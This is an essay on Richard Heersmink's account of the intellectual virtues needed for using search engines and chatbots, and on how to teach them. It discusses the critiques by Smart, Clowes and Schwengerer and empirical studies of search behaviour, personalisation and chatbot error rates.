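# Richard Heersmink on intellectual virtues for using search engines, and how to teach them

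## Heersmink's question and the idea of intellectual virtue

Virtue epistemology is an approach to knowledge that starts from the qualities of good thinkers. Most modern theories of knowledge start from individual beliefs and ask what makes them justified. In *A Virtue Epistemology of the Internet*, Richard Heersmink (2017), a philosopher of cognitive science and technology, asks how a person can use the Internet, and search engines above all, in an epistemically virtuous way ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief). He lists nine character traits, including curiosity, carefulness and autonomy, and proposes that schools and universities teach these traits and test for them.

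Heersmink was then a lecturer at Macquarie University in Sydney. He had taken his doctorate there in 2014, after first degrees in biotechnology and biochemistry. In 2022 he moved to Tilburg University in the Netherlands, where he is an assistant professor. Two of the 2026 talks Tilburg lists for him deal with large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and "cognitive deskilling", the loss of mental skills that people stop practising.

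The worries behind his question were already familiar in 2017. A search engine can put false pages at the top. If it ranks results partly by a user's past searches and visits, it may show people what they already believe. Its suggested search terms can misdirect an inquiry from the start, and the writers on blogs and forums are sometimes anonymous non-experts. Heersmink still thinks the Internet generally does its users more epistemic good than harm, provided they stay cautious, and he does not conclude that people should search less. He claims that virtuous use makes true beliefs, understanding and knowledge more likely but does not guarantee them. He also says it will strongly improve the way people seek information, which he supports with arguments and examples but no measurement.

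### Two kinds of virtue

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, virtue epistemologists share two commitments. They treat the study of knowledge as normative, asking how people ought to think, which psychology alone cannot settle. They also judge thinkers before beliefs. A virtue epistemologist explains what is wrong with a belief by pointing to the haste of the person who formed it, much as a virtue ethicist may explain what is wrong with an act by pointing to the spite behind it.

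Virtue epistemologists disagree about what counts as an intellectual virtue. Virtue reliabilists, such as Ernest Sosa, whose work started the movement in the early 1980s, mean dependable faculties such as sight and memory. A witness who reads a number plate correctly from across the street shows a virtue of this kind. Virtue responsibilists, among them Lorraine Code, James Montmarquet and Linda Zagzebski, mean traits that a person acquires and cultivates, such as open-mindedness. An example is the trait a reporter shows by ringing a third source because the first two may have copied from each other.

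There may be no point in arguing over which of these are the real virtues. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, both camps describe genuine intellectual excellences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that even reliabilists need character traits such as courage and perseverance, since these can help explain how someone reached the truth.

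Heersmink does not take a side in this debate. He focuses on traits because they are more malleable than faculties and more open to education, though he grants that using the internet also requires faculties such as sight and memory. This choice means he has to show that the traits lead to truth. A reliabilist counts a faculty as a virtue because it is reliable, so its link to truth is part of the definition. Heersmink also defines intellectual virtues as traits that lead to truth and reduce error, but whether curiosity or tenacity does this for someone looking at search results is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on which pages the search engine has found.

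### How much virtue can promise

Heersmink contrasts his claim with Zagzebski's to show that his is modest. In *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), she defined knowledge as cognitive contact with reality that arises out of acts of intellectual virtue. He takes this to mean that virtue automatically leads to knowledge, and he replies that even a virtuous person will sometimes end up with a false belief.

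Zagzebski would agree with that answer. She allows that an intellectually virtuous person can miss the truth, though not through an act of intellectual virtue. In *What is Knowledge*, she sets three conditions for such an act. It arises from the motive proper to the virtue, it is what people with that virtue characteristically do in the circumstances, and it reaches the truth because of those two features. A careful and honest inquiry that ends in a falsehood fails the last condition, so it is not an act of intellectual virtue in her sense.

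She illustrates this with a judge who weighs the evidence impeccably, wants justice, and convicts the wrong man through bad luck. She would praise the judge but would not call the verdict an act of justice. Then, by a second accident, someone secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, and the judge sentences the right man. The outcome is now correct, but the good judging did not produce it, so the act does not earn full praise. A belief that is true by luck falls short of knowledge in the same way.

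So Zagzebski and Heersmink differ more in their aims than in how far they trust virtuous people. Zagzebski wants to define knowledge, and her definition has to include success. Heersmink wants to give advice, which people need before they know whether a search will succeed. Zagzebski's account still suits his purpose fairly well in one respect, because it allows a learner who does not yet have a virtue to perform acts of that virtue.

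### What a virtue consists of

Heersmink bases his account of what makes up a virtue on the work of Jason Baehr, a philosopher at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles, who distinguishes four dimensions: motivation, feeling, competence and judgement. To take open-mindedness as an example, suppose a doctor has settled on a diagnosis and a younger colleague proposes a different one.

To be open-minded in the relevant sense, the doctor has to want to know what is wrong with the patient, not just to look broad-minded in front of the ward. She can also want to cure the patient. Baehr (2023), in *Educating for Good Thinking*, describes a widely held view that people need to care about truth at least partly for its own sake. Her feelings matter too. She is pleased when the new diagnosis explains a symptom that never quite fitted, and bothered that she had dismissed the symptom. Motive and feeling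 would achieve little without competence, which for open-mindedness is perspective-switching, the ability to put one's own view aside and take up another. Finally, she needs the judgement to tell when to use that ability, which may be worth an hour on a puzzling case with a serious rival diagnosis but not on a broken wrist that shows clearly on an X-ray.

The four dimensions are not equally important. By 2023 Baehr had dropped feeling from his list of primary dimensions, partly because he thinks a person can have a virtue minimally without it and needs it only to have the virtue fully. That seems right, since a doctor who switches perspectives well, for good reasons and at the right moment, but takes no pleasure in it, hardly seems closed-minded.

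Judgement also explains why Heersmink, following Aristotle, calls a virtue a mean between two vices. He first gives most of the virtues a single opposite, such as apathy for curiosity and arrogance for humility. He then draws on the philosopher Heather Battaly to describe open-mindedness more precisely, as a mean between dogmatism and naivety. A dogmatic person considers too few alternatives, a naive person considers too many, and an open-minded person considers the right number. Baehr finds similar excesses in other virtues. Someone who obsesses about her own limitations may be servile when she means to be humble, and someone who dreads trivial mistakes may be scrupulous when she means to be careful.

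The mean varies from case to case, so no rule fixes it in advance, and it is not a halfway point. The right number of rival diagnoses to consider might be four in one case and none in another. This is a realistic description of good thinking, but it gives rather little guidance, because telling people to "consider the right number" doesn't help those who lack a sense of what that number is.

Heersmink takes his nine virtues, and their division into three groups, from Baehr's book *Cultivating Good Minds* (2015):

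- Curiosity, intellectual autonomy and intellectual humility get an inquiry started.
- Attentiveness, intellectual carefulness and intellectual thoroughness keep it on the right track.
- Open-mindedness, intellectual courage and intellectual tenacity get a person past obstacles.

The number of virtues is not fixed. Baehr (2021) still uses nine in *Deep in Thought*, a guide for teachers, but *Intellectual Virtues*, a Loyola Marymount University page about a teaching project that draws on his work, lists charity as a tenth. Heersmink says that the virtues overlap, some matter more than others in a given situation, and the list is not exhaustive.

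### Facts in memory against skill in finding them

The background to the 2017 paper is a dispute about memory. The writer Nicholas Carr, in *The Shallows* (2011), and the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, in *Mind Change* (2014), had argued that people who rely on the Internet remember less and so know less. Socrates makes a similar complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where he predicts that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop practising their memory. Carr argues that a brain, unlike a computer, goes on processing what it has taken in and connects it with what it already holds. People who use the Web as a substitute for memory skip that work, and he fears that they will empty their minds. Greenfield adds that someone who remembers only where to find answers has no facts to connect into a view of the world.

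Both drew in part on experiments that Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published in 2011. The participants had to remember trivia, for instance that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. The researchers told them that a folder on a computer held some of the statements and not others. People recalled a statement less well when they expected to find it on the computer, and they often knew where it was without being able to recall it exactly. Psychologists call this the Google effect.

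Heersmink (2016), in *The Internet, Cognitive Enhancement, and the Values of Cognition*, began his reply by noting that nobody in these experiments used Google or any information on the Web. The participants, 46 Harvard undergraduates by his account, had no particular reason to care about ostriches. People probably make more effort to remember a train time, because getting it wrong means missing the train. Heersmink said the evidence was too weak for strong conclusions about harm, though he did not deny that the Internet changes memory.

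He then supposed that the loss is real and asked what people get in exchange. He compared a person who remembers fewer facts but can reach vast amounts of information with one who remembers more but can reach far less. Mental skills have intrinsic value, meaning that they are worth having for their own sake, and instrumental value, which lies in what they allow people to do. Intrinsic value is little help in comparing the two people. A better memory is worth more than a worse one, but Heersmink sees no way to say whether a good memory is worth more, in itself, than skill in solving problems.

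So he turned to instrumental value, arguing that in an information society the skills of navigating, evaluating, comparing and synthesising online information are usually worth more than a large stock of remembered facts. He pointed to the Internet's benefits for education, navigation, journalism and scholarship, and concluded that people gain more than they lose. In a later blog post, Heersmink added that which mental skills to value is a question for public debate, and that philosophers cannot settle it by reasoning alone.

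This conclusion depends on users' skills. *The Internet as cognitive enhancement* argues against it that access to information does not by itself enhance anyone's cognition, and that the Internet currently fails to do so. Heersmink can accept the first claim, because his comparison assumes that users have the right sort of digital literacy. The second is harder for him, because he wrote in 2017 that most people's Internet skills are underdeveloped. If so, the exchange he defends is a good one for skilled searchers, but it is unclear whether it is good for everyone else. He proposes the nine virtues as a way to close the gap between the two groups.

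The reply answers Carr's point about storing facts better than his point about connecting them. Anyone who judges a web page judges it against what she already knows, so remembering facts is part of the skill as well as an alternative to it. Heersmink partly allows for this. He says that knowledge in memory will always be useful because Internet access is never perfect, and on his account a careful thinker needs logic and critical thinking as they apply to the subject at hand.

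### Truth and selfhood

Heersmink values the intellectual virtues for two reasons. They have instrumental value because they help people reach the truth, and they are part of who a person is. On the second point he agrees with Zagzebski, who holds that virtues are deep qualities of a person and closely tied to her selfhood. People enjoy using their minds, and a curious person who learns something new online finds it rewarding. Heersmink made a related point in 2016, when he noted that people whose mental skills change after a stroke or an accident often experience an unwelcome change in their identity. Loyola Marymount University similarly holds that intellectual virtues make people better as persons and are part of human flourishing.

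The appeal to selfhood would hold even if search engines returned only true pages. Being careful would then lead a searcher to few extra truths, but she would still lose something by giving it up. The appeal doesn't settle the disagreement with Carr, though, because Heersmink holds that remembering also has intrinsic value and helps to make people who they are. A reader who prizes a well-stocked memory can therefore make the same appeal. If the searcher's virtues deserve priority over remembered facts, the reason has to be that they help people find the truth, which depends on how people actually fare when they search.

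## Looking something up with a search engine

Heersmink illustrates the virtues with one search, in which someone asks Google "What happened to the dinosaurs?" He took the question from the philosopher Michael Lynch, who reports in *The Internet of Us* (2016) that Google answered it with a passage from a creationist website. Heersmink uses the term "online intellectual virtues" for the nine ordinary intellectual virtues when they are held by someone who also knows how the tool works.

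### Wording the query

A search starts with curiosity, the wish to understand something for its own sake. An apathetic person never searches, or does so only because a quiz is coming up. But a curious person still has to choose the words of the query, which determine much of what the search engine returns.

According to Heersmink, Google's autocomplete in 2017 suggested two terms that the user had searched for before and two that people nearby had searched for, or four local ones if the term was new to the user. When he typed "vaccines" in Sydney that June, the first suggestion was the false claim "vaccines cause autism". The other three, such as "vaccines Australia", could have been useful. A parent looking for a vaccination schedule might end up investigating the debunked claim instead. She needs intellectual autonomy, the willingness and ability to think for oneself, which is compatible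 with trusting experts. A parent who lacks it depends on others, in this case by letting her neighbours' searches determine what she looks up.

Searchers can also mislead themselves by writing slanted queries. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a query to learn more about each. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged which way each query leaned. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the queries were slanted, and the slant correlated weakly with the writer's existing beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was higher, at 0.34, among 713 other people who picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of this second group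 said they were looking for confirmation, so most of the slant seems to be unintended.

A slanted query then changes what people think. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned participants to google phrases such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, opinions afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase. In a laboratory study, 346 Dutch students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

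These results are a good argument for intellectual humility, which means knowing one's limits and the mistakes one is prone to. An arrogant searcher assumes her query is neutral. Heersmink extends humility to the tool's limits, so a humble searcher also learns what Google does badly. Awareness may not be enough, though. When Leung and Urminsky asked people, before they searched, to consider how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs, the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups shrank from about 1.7 points to 0.9 on a seven-point scale. But one prompt is a poor substitute for a trained habit, so this is not a fair test of the virtue.

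By this standard, "What happened to the dinosaurs?" is a good query because it does not favour any answer. Heersmink suggests that a thorough searcher might also try "Why did the dinosaurs go extinct?" or use operators, as in "dinosaurs + extinct − creationism". The minus sign excludes pages containing the word after it.

That last query assumes part of the answer. This is fine for someone who already knows that creationism is false and wants the details of the extinction. But Heersmink is also concerned with people who have not made up their minds, and he wants them to compare conflicting sources. For them, the minus sign removes one side before the comparison starts. It is also a poor filter, because it drops pages on which palaeontologists explain what is wrong with creationism and keeps creationist pages that, like the passage Lynch quotes, do not use the word.

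### Reading the results page

As Heersmink describes it, Google's basic ranking method was PageRank, which estimates a page's importance from the number and quality of the links pointing to it. Links show that a page is prominent, but a prominent page can still be wrong. Personalised search then adjusted the order of results based on each user's history. Above the links, Google sometimes showed a featured snippet, which was a passage taken from a web page and presented as an answer.

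Lynch's snippet contained an explanation of dinosaurs "in terms of thousands of years of history" and a complaint that people use them to "indoctrinate" others with the idea that the earth is millions of years old. According to Heersmink, creationists got it shown through search engine optimisation, which aims to make a site rank higher. He concludes that an autonomous searcher should read snippets, rankings and suggestions with some scepticism.

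Smart and Clowes (2021), in *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, doubt that the example proves much. They ran the same query on 20 October 2020 and got a snippet saying that the dinosaurs died out about 65.5 million years ago. A newly installed virtual machine with no search history gave a similar result, so personalisation probably was not the reason. The creationist passage had dropped to the middle of the second page. They also asked three systems ten history questions, such as who founded the Methodist movement. Google answered all ten correctly, Microsoft's Bing gave one unclear response, and Apple's assistant Siri gave four.

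Ten questions are too few to generalise from, as Smart and Clowes say. The questions are also easy, with short, settled answers that nobody has much reason to distort. Smart and Clowes also argue that Lynch's snippet gave no answer, rather than a false one, because it only pointed him to the Bible. That seems too generous, since a reader who believed the snippet would put the dinosaurs within the last few thousand years.

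Schwengerer (2021), in *Revisiting Online Intellectual Virtues*, also points out that the algorithms change soon after someone publishes an embarrassing result, and that outsiders can't tell whether the search engine has improved or has only hidden the known case. If so, a famous query is about the worst one to rerun. The results page has changed too, now that Microsoft has built an AI model into Bing and Google puts AI-written summaries above many of its results.

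#### Does personalisation trap people?

Heersmink says he and his neighbour would get different results for "social epistemology" because he has read so much about it. Following the philosopher Thomas Simpson, he worries about filter bubbles, in which people see mainly pages that agree with them. The virtue at risk is open-mindedness, the willingness to consider other views and change one's mind if they are better founded.

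The best-known measurement gives this worry only limited support. For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) recruited 200 American Google users and had each user's browser run 80 searches, while two fresh accounts ran the same searches at the same time. Any differences between the two fresh accounts were noise, so the team counted only the extra differences between them and the real user as personalisation. On average, 11.7% of results were personalised. Personalisation was rarer near the top of the page, and factual queries such as "what is gout" were among the least affected. Much of it was local, such as links to the nearest branch of a shop.

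Hannák and colleagues then built accounts with invented histories to find the cause. Ten of these accounts ran 24 news searches a day for a month, and each always clicked on its assigned news site when it appeared. Google did not rank those sites higher. Only a user's location and whether she was logged in made a measurable difference, apart from searches made within about the last ten minutes. For example, someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters also saw its Hawaiian shops. These findings do not fit the story about the neighbour, but the measurements date from 2012 and 2013, and the team warned that they might not hold for long.

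They may not have held. For *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), researchers used bots in several countries to search for the Israel-Palestine conflict on Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. Browsing history changed the results significantly on Google and DuckDuckGo, which both claim to limit this kind of personalisation. It had the least effect on Yahoo, which admits to more personalisation. Heersmink passes on Simpson's advice to turn personalisation off or switch to DuckDuckGo, but switching may now help less than it did. Still, a filter bubble requires results that flatter the user, and results that vary with browsing history don't necessarily do that.

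Smart (2018), in *(Fake?) News Alert*, suggests worrying less. Personalisation mostly affects the lower results, so people's bad habit of clicking near the top may largely protect them from it. This is right about personalisation, but Lynch's snippet was at the very top of the page, and searchers who stick to the top risk being manipulated instead.

Smart's other reason is that if personalised search keeps different people attached to different ideas, a group may explore more possibilities and avoid settling too early on one. He presents this as a possibility that needs research. It would require people to combine their findings at some point, and even then it would not help the individual who wants to know what happened to the dinosaurs.

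On present evidence, the searcher's own wording seems to threaten open-mindedness at least as much as the ranking of results does. The effect Leung and Urminsky found does not require the search engine to treat users differently.

### Choosing a page and staying on it

Intellectual carefulness is the disposition to avoid mistakes, and it includes knowing where people commonly make them. Heersmink's example of carelessness is a hasty searcher who opens only the first result.

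He bases this partly on an eye-tracking experiment in which Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues gave American college students ten search tasks (*In Google we trust*, 2007). One group saw Google's results in their real order, another saw the first two swapped, and a third saw the whole list in reverse order. The students strongly preferred links near the top, even when the descriptions were less relevant. Those who saw the altered lists looked harder but succeeded less often.

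Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Position again affected where the students looked, but relevance now had much more influence on what they clicked. Google's first result drew up to 80% of first clicks in the normal order and about half when it was at the bottom of the page. This is encouraging, but most of the students were in library studies or related subjects and may have had lessons in searching. They also rated relevance after finishing each task, so some may have rated a result highly because they had chosen it. At most, the replication suggests that such carefulness can be learned.

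Once a page is open, the searcher needs attentiveness, which keeps her mind on the task and on the details that matter. Failing to do this is neglect, as when she follows a link to a dinosaur film and is reading about its cast twenty minutes later. Heersmink agrees with Carr that the Web encourages hurried, distracted reading. He recommends mindfulness exercises or a program such as Cold Turkey Blocker, which blocks chosen sites at chosen times. He says that someone who uses such a program offloads attentiveness onto software.

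But offloading a virtue to a program doesn't give her that virtue. The blocker keeps the film site closed, but it can't make her notice that an article on dinosaurs gives no source for its dates. She also doesn't practise resisting distractions while the program blocks them. Installing it may well be wise, and it shows some humility about her willpower. A teacher who wanted to build attentiveness would still have to take the program away at some point.

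### Comparing sources

Heersmink's searcher now opens several pages and weighs them against each other. If they conflict with what she believes, she needs intellectual courage as well as open-mindedness. Intellectual courage, the opposite of conformity, means accepting a possible loss or harm in order to learn, a definition Heersmink takes from Baehr.

Heersmink remarks that a dogmatic creationist is unlikely to look up evolution on Wikipedia, and that a geologist is unlikely to consult creationist websites. But the creationist may lose beliefs that she shares with her family and church, so she needs courage to open the page, while the geologist risks little more than an hour of her time. If open-mindedness means considering the right number of alternatives, the geologist can skip those sites and still be open-minded, because she already has good reason to reject the claims on them.

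A study by Leung and Urminsky suggests that many searchers are willing to consider another view but don't go looking for one. The researchers built their own search engine and asked 770 people to look up how thinking ability changes with age. Half saw results for their own query, and half saw a mixture of favourable and unfavourable results. The second group ended up more positive about ageing and found the results just as useful and relevant. The study measured how far beliefs moved, not whether they became truer. A search engine could show searchers some of the views they don't look for, and Gorichanaz, in *Virtuous search*, accordingly seeks ways to develop the virtues in the system and in society as well as in the searcher.

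Comparing sources can also backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles and professional fact-checkers supplied the correct verdicts. In the first, encouraging people to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, people judged an article, searched online, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly rejected a false article, 17.6% switched to believing it, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one switched to rejecting it.

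The fifth experiment suggests a reason. A browser plug-in recorded what Google returned, and the harm appeared among people whose results included a fair share of unreliable news sites. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no worse off than people who had not searched. The wording of queries mattered here too. About 9% of queries copied the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article contained the phrase "engineered famine". Of the queries that included "engineered", 63% returned unreliable results, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Aslett and colleagues did not assign people to good or bad results, so the experiment does not prove that the results caused the false beliefs.

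The finding is a problem for the view that thoroughness means looking at more pages. Unreliable sites often reuse each other's stories, so five pages that agree may amount to one source. The finding fits Heersmink's view better if the searcher also words her searches carefully, and people with higher digital literacy did copy headlines less often. Searching also had a benefit in the same experiment, where it raised belief in true articles by 15 points.

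A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, had the opposite result. After 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them, their ratings of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But they had already leaned towards doubt, and the drop was small in absolute terms. Whether checking helps probably depends on what the search turns up, as the fifth experiment suggests.

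### Knowing when to stop

Intellectual thoroughness is the disposition to look for deeper understanding and to connect facts. Heersmink names no opposite for it, but superficiality fits his description. Intellectual tenacity is persistence despite difficulty. He calls its opposite indecisiveness, although giving up too soon seems closer.

A searcher cannot tell from either virtue when she has done enough. The dinosaur query returned 790,000 results in May 2017. At one page a minute, eight hours a day, reading them all would take about four and a half years. Heersmink does not ask for this. He says a thorough person continues until she properly understands, and a tenacious one until she finds what she is looking for. The second rule is risky, because someone who is looking for confirmation will stop as soon as she gets it.

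Simply searching again is not much better. Leung and Urminsky had half of 130 participants run a second search on caffeine. These participants' final beliefs stayed at least as close to their original ones as after a single search. The sample was small, but there was no sign that people used the second search to correct the slant of the first.

Elsewhere in the paper, Heersmink does limit how much a searcher must do. He adopts Miller and Record's view that a responsible person need not do more than is practicable, given her abilities and circumstances. A schoolchild with one evening therefore need not research a question as thoroughly as a museum curator. But this limit only covers stopping for lack of time or skill, and a searcher with a free weekend also needs to know when she has read enough.

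Schwengerer comes closer by arguing from the idea that a virtue is a mean between two extremes. A careful person neither believes too quickly, like a careless one, nor fears to believe at all, like a timid one. The right amount of care depends on the source. If Wikipedia is reliable, a reader who questions every line is too careful and misses many true beliefs. So people would need online virtues even if the Internet held no special dangers, and the case for these virtues does not depend on whether Google still returns creationist snippets.

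The argument works, but here too the mean gives little guidance by itself, because people need some idea of how reliable the source is to take the right amount of care. Schwengerer accepts this and gives background knowledge of the source a large role.

A usable stopping rule would also have to account for how serious a mistake would be. The searcher could stop when sources that did not copy from each other agree and one more page is unlikely to change her mind enough to matter. For the year of the French Revolution, that may mean reading one line at the top of the page. For the dinosaurs, it might mean reading a museum's website and an encyclopaedia article. A parent deciding about a vaccine should probably search for longer, and then ask a doctor.

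## Accepting an answer without checking it: search engines and chatbots

People don't compare sources for every fact they look up, and they are usually right not to. It is harder to say why this is reasonable, and whether they or the people who built the tool deserve the credit.

### A perfectly safe Internet

Smart imagines an Internet on which security technology and automatic fact-checking guarantee that everything is true. Paul believes whatever he reads there without a thought. Sophia is cautious and watches for fake news, although there is no longer any. If knowledge requires intellectual virtue, Paul knows very little, because he owes his true beliefs to the engineers and not to his character. Smart thinks this verdict is wrong, because Paul cannot be misled and it seems odd to deny that he knows things. Sophia's caution doesn't prevent any errors, and she may even end up with fewer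 true beliefs than Paul.

Smart concludes that knowledge does not require virtue, so he asks why efforts to deal with the Internet's faults should be based on virtue. He considers building a safer Internet just as important as teaching people to cope with the present one. One of his examples is blockchain, which stores records in linked blocks so that nobody can alter one without breaking the chain. If climate sensors stored their readings this way, the readings would be very hard to doctor later. But as Smart says, a record protected from tampering may still have been false from the start.

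The case is a stronger objection to Zagzebski's definition of knowledge than to Heersmink's advice, because Smart agrees that Paul's habits would serve him badly on today's Internet.

Sophia is not a good model of virtue either. If the right amount of care depends on the source, she is too careful for a perfectly safe Internet, where a virtuous user would believe as readily as Paul does. That user and Paul would behave differently when using a less safe source. Smart suggests that virtue appeals to philosophers partly because people keep it wherever they go. He doubts that this matters much to people who are always connected to a safe source, but few people get all their information from one such source.

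### Tools as parts of the mind

A more general defence of believing as Paul does is that people rarely check their own memories before acting on them, and some philosophers hold that a tool can work like a memory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed this idea, the extended mind, in 1998. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if her memory is part of her mind, his notebook is part of his.

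A notebook counts as part of its owner's mind only if it meets certain conditions. Otto nearly always has his with him, finds things in it easily, and believes what he reads in it without scrutiny, as Inga believes her memory. Schwengerer (2020), in *Online Intellectual Virtues and the Extended Mind*, argues that this last condition, called automatic endorsement, conflicts with Heersmink's virtues.

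Heersmink invents a museum worker called Gotto, who has a poor memory and often talks to people about historical events. Gotto looks these up on his phone, accepts what the first websites say and immediately repeats it. He meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions, so the Web is part of his mind. But he doesn't judge his sources, look for their likely mistakes or consider other results, so he lacks autonomy, carefulness and open-mindedness.

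A defender of Gotto could reply that nobody asks virtuous people to scrutinise their memories in this way, and that if the Web functions as his memory, he need not scrutinise it either. Schwengerer answers that it is much easier to plant a falsehood in a tool than in a brain. Anyone who gets hold of Otto's notebook can write in it that there is a Greek restaurant on 27th Street, and Otto will go there when he next wants Greek food. Websites and rankings are also fairly easy to manipulate, so a careful person is more suspicious of them than of her own memories.

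On Clark and Chalmers's view, a user cannot both have the Web as part of her mind and use it virtuously. Schwengerer wants to allow both, so he draws on Heersmink's 2015 account, in which a tool can be part of a mind to varying degrees along eight dimensions. Schwengerer's example is Sgotto, who has the same job and bad memory as Gotto but reads through the search results, chooses the most promising site, and takes longer to answer.

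| Dimension | What it measures | Sgotto's use of Google |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | The directions in which information passes between person and tool | Mostly one way, from Google to him |
| Reliability | How often he uses the tool in his thinking | High |
| Durability | How lasting his relationship with the tool is | High |
| Trust | How far he takes its information to be correct | Low |
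| Procedural transparency | How little effort it takes to operate | Low |
| Informational transparency | How little effort it takes to understand what it provides | Not very high |
| Individualisation | How closely it fits him in particular | Some, depending on personalisation |
| Transformation | How far it changes what his mind can do | Some |

"Reliability" here means frequency of use, not accuracy. Sgotto scores low on trust and procedural transparency because checking takes effort, but based on his other scores, Schwengerer says that Google is part of Sgotto's mind to a fair degree.

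Smart and Clowes doubt that low trust is enough to protect him. In Google's case, individualisation means personalised search, which critics blame for bias. Ease of use is also a risk, because people tend to judge a statement true when they can process it easily. So the properties that tie a tool closely to a person's mind can also endanger that person's knowledge. They add that a defender of Clark and Chalmers could accept that Google Search is a poor candidate for the extended mind and look at other systems. A search engine finds pages and leaves the user to check them, so using it as the example is bound to make intellectual virtue look necessary.

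In his 2021 reply, Schwengerer argues that these other dimensions do harm only by raising trust. An easily read page misleads Sgotto only if the ease makes him think the page is true, and the trust dimension measures how far he takes information to be correct. If he keeps his trust at the right level, the other scores can rise without harm. Schwengerer admits that keeping it there in practice is an open challenge.

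This works for ease of reading but less well for personalisation. Suppose Sgotto judges every page on his screen correctly, but the one that would have changed his mind is ranked too low for him to see. His evidence is one-sided even though he has not trusted any page too much. He could guard against this by doubting that the list is complete, which is different from doubting the pages on it.

### Earning trust before giving it

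Smart and Clowes propose that people use their virtues earlier, to find out which systems are reliable and for what. Someone might trust Google to answer trivia questions, for example, but remain wary of the pages it finds. Once she knows a system is reliable, she may automatically endorse its answers. Smart and Clowes compare this with friendship. People choose their friends with some care, but a person who keeps monitoring a friend's every move does not really trust him.

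Schwengerer accepts the proposal but thinks it leaves out a second step. Virtue first helps a person learn how trustworthy a system is, and then regulates how she uses it in light of what she has learned.

The second step seems necessary. A student might check a dozen of Google's answers about kings and battles, find them all correct, and then ask whether she can take two medicines together. Her checks give her little reason to trust the answer about medicines, and she has to notice that. She also has to notice when the system changes. Smart and Clowes partly allow for this, since they tie trust to particular purposes and say that a system whose reliability varies over time calls for caution. The student doesn't have to check every date, but she has to keep paying some attention.

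### Why chatbots are hard to judge

A chatbot makes the first step harder because the same system answers questions about everything, from kings to medicines. Heersmink, de Rooij and two other colleagues at Tilburg addressed this problem in 2024 in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. They distinguish trust, a user's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. Ideally, users match their trust to the system's trustworthiness, which is called trust calibration. The researchers argue that two features of chatbots make this harder.

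One problem is that chatbots are opaque. Users do not know exactly which texts a company trained its model on, and even experts struggle to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Opacity alone does not have to rule out trust. Most people can't follow a climate scientist's calculations either, but the philosopher Alvin Goldman has pointed out that they can still look at her track record, her biases, and what other experts think of her. Heersmink and colleagues find that these checks work less well for chatbots. ChatGPT had passed legal and medical exams by 2023, but a model may do worse on subjects that are rare in its training data, and users cannot see which subjects those are. Experts can check individual answers, but nobody can vouch for every answer a chatbot gives.

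The other feature is fluency. A regular user of a chatbot stops noticing the interface, as an experienced carpenter stops noticing the hammer. The answers are easy to understand, sound confident and use the word "I", so they look like testimony from someone who knows. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that people may normally accept what they can understand, because intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source. Other philosophers require positive reasons for believing a speaker, but a smooth and consistent delivery can easily be mistaken for such a reason, even though a chatbot's false answers can be as articulate as its true ones.

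The paper's own tests are now out of date. In March 2023 Heersmink asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. The paper reports the wrong answer as 1802 in one place and 1815 in another, while Google's featured snippet gave 1503. By July ChatGPT was answering 1502. When asked for an essay on the extended mind with references, ChatGPT and Google's Bard both invented publications. Bard credited one book to "Sutton" and "Levy", apparently the philosophers John Sutton and Neil Levy, who never wrote a book together.

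A reader who knew nothing about Leonardo could have caught this mistake in seconds by searching Google, where the first ten results all had the right date for the painting. Heersmink and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that someone who doesn't already know a subject cannot detect such errors, and they later recommend cross-checking. But the reader would have needed a reason to check, and a fluent answer doesn't provide one.

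### Errors and checking since 2025

In a later and larger test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy errors. News is a hard test because it changes daily, and companies have since replaced these models, so the figures do not measure how often a chatbot of late 2026 gets a settled historical date wrong.

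Many AI answers now come with links, one of the remedies that Heersmink and colleagues asked for. But links do little to correct misplaced trust if people don't open them, and few people seem to. The Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it did not. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of those visits. Pew did not assign the summaries at random, so the searches with and without them may differ in other ways. Many of these people may also have had simple questions and good reason to stop at the summary.

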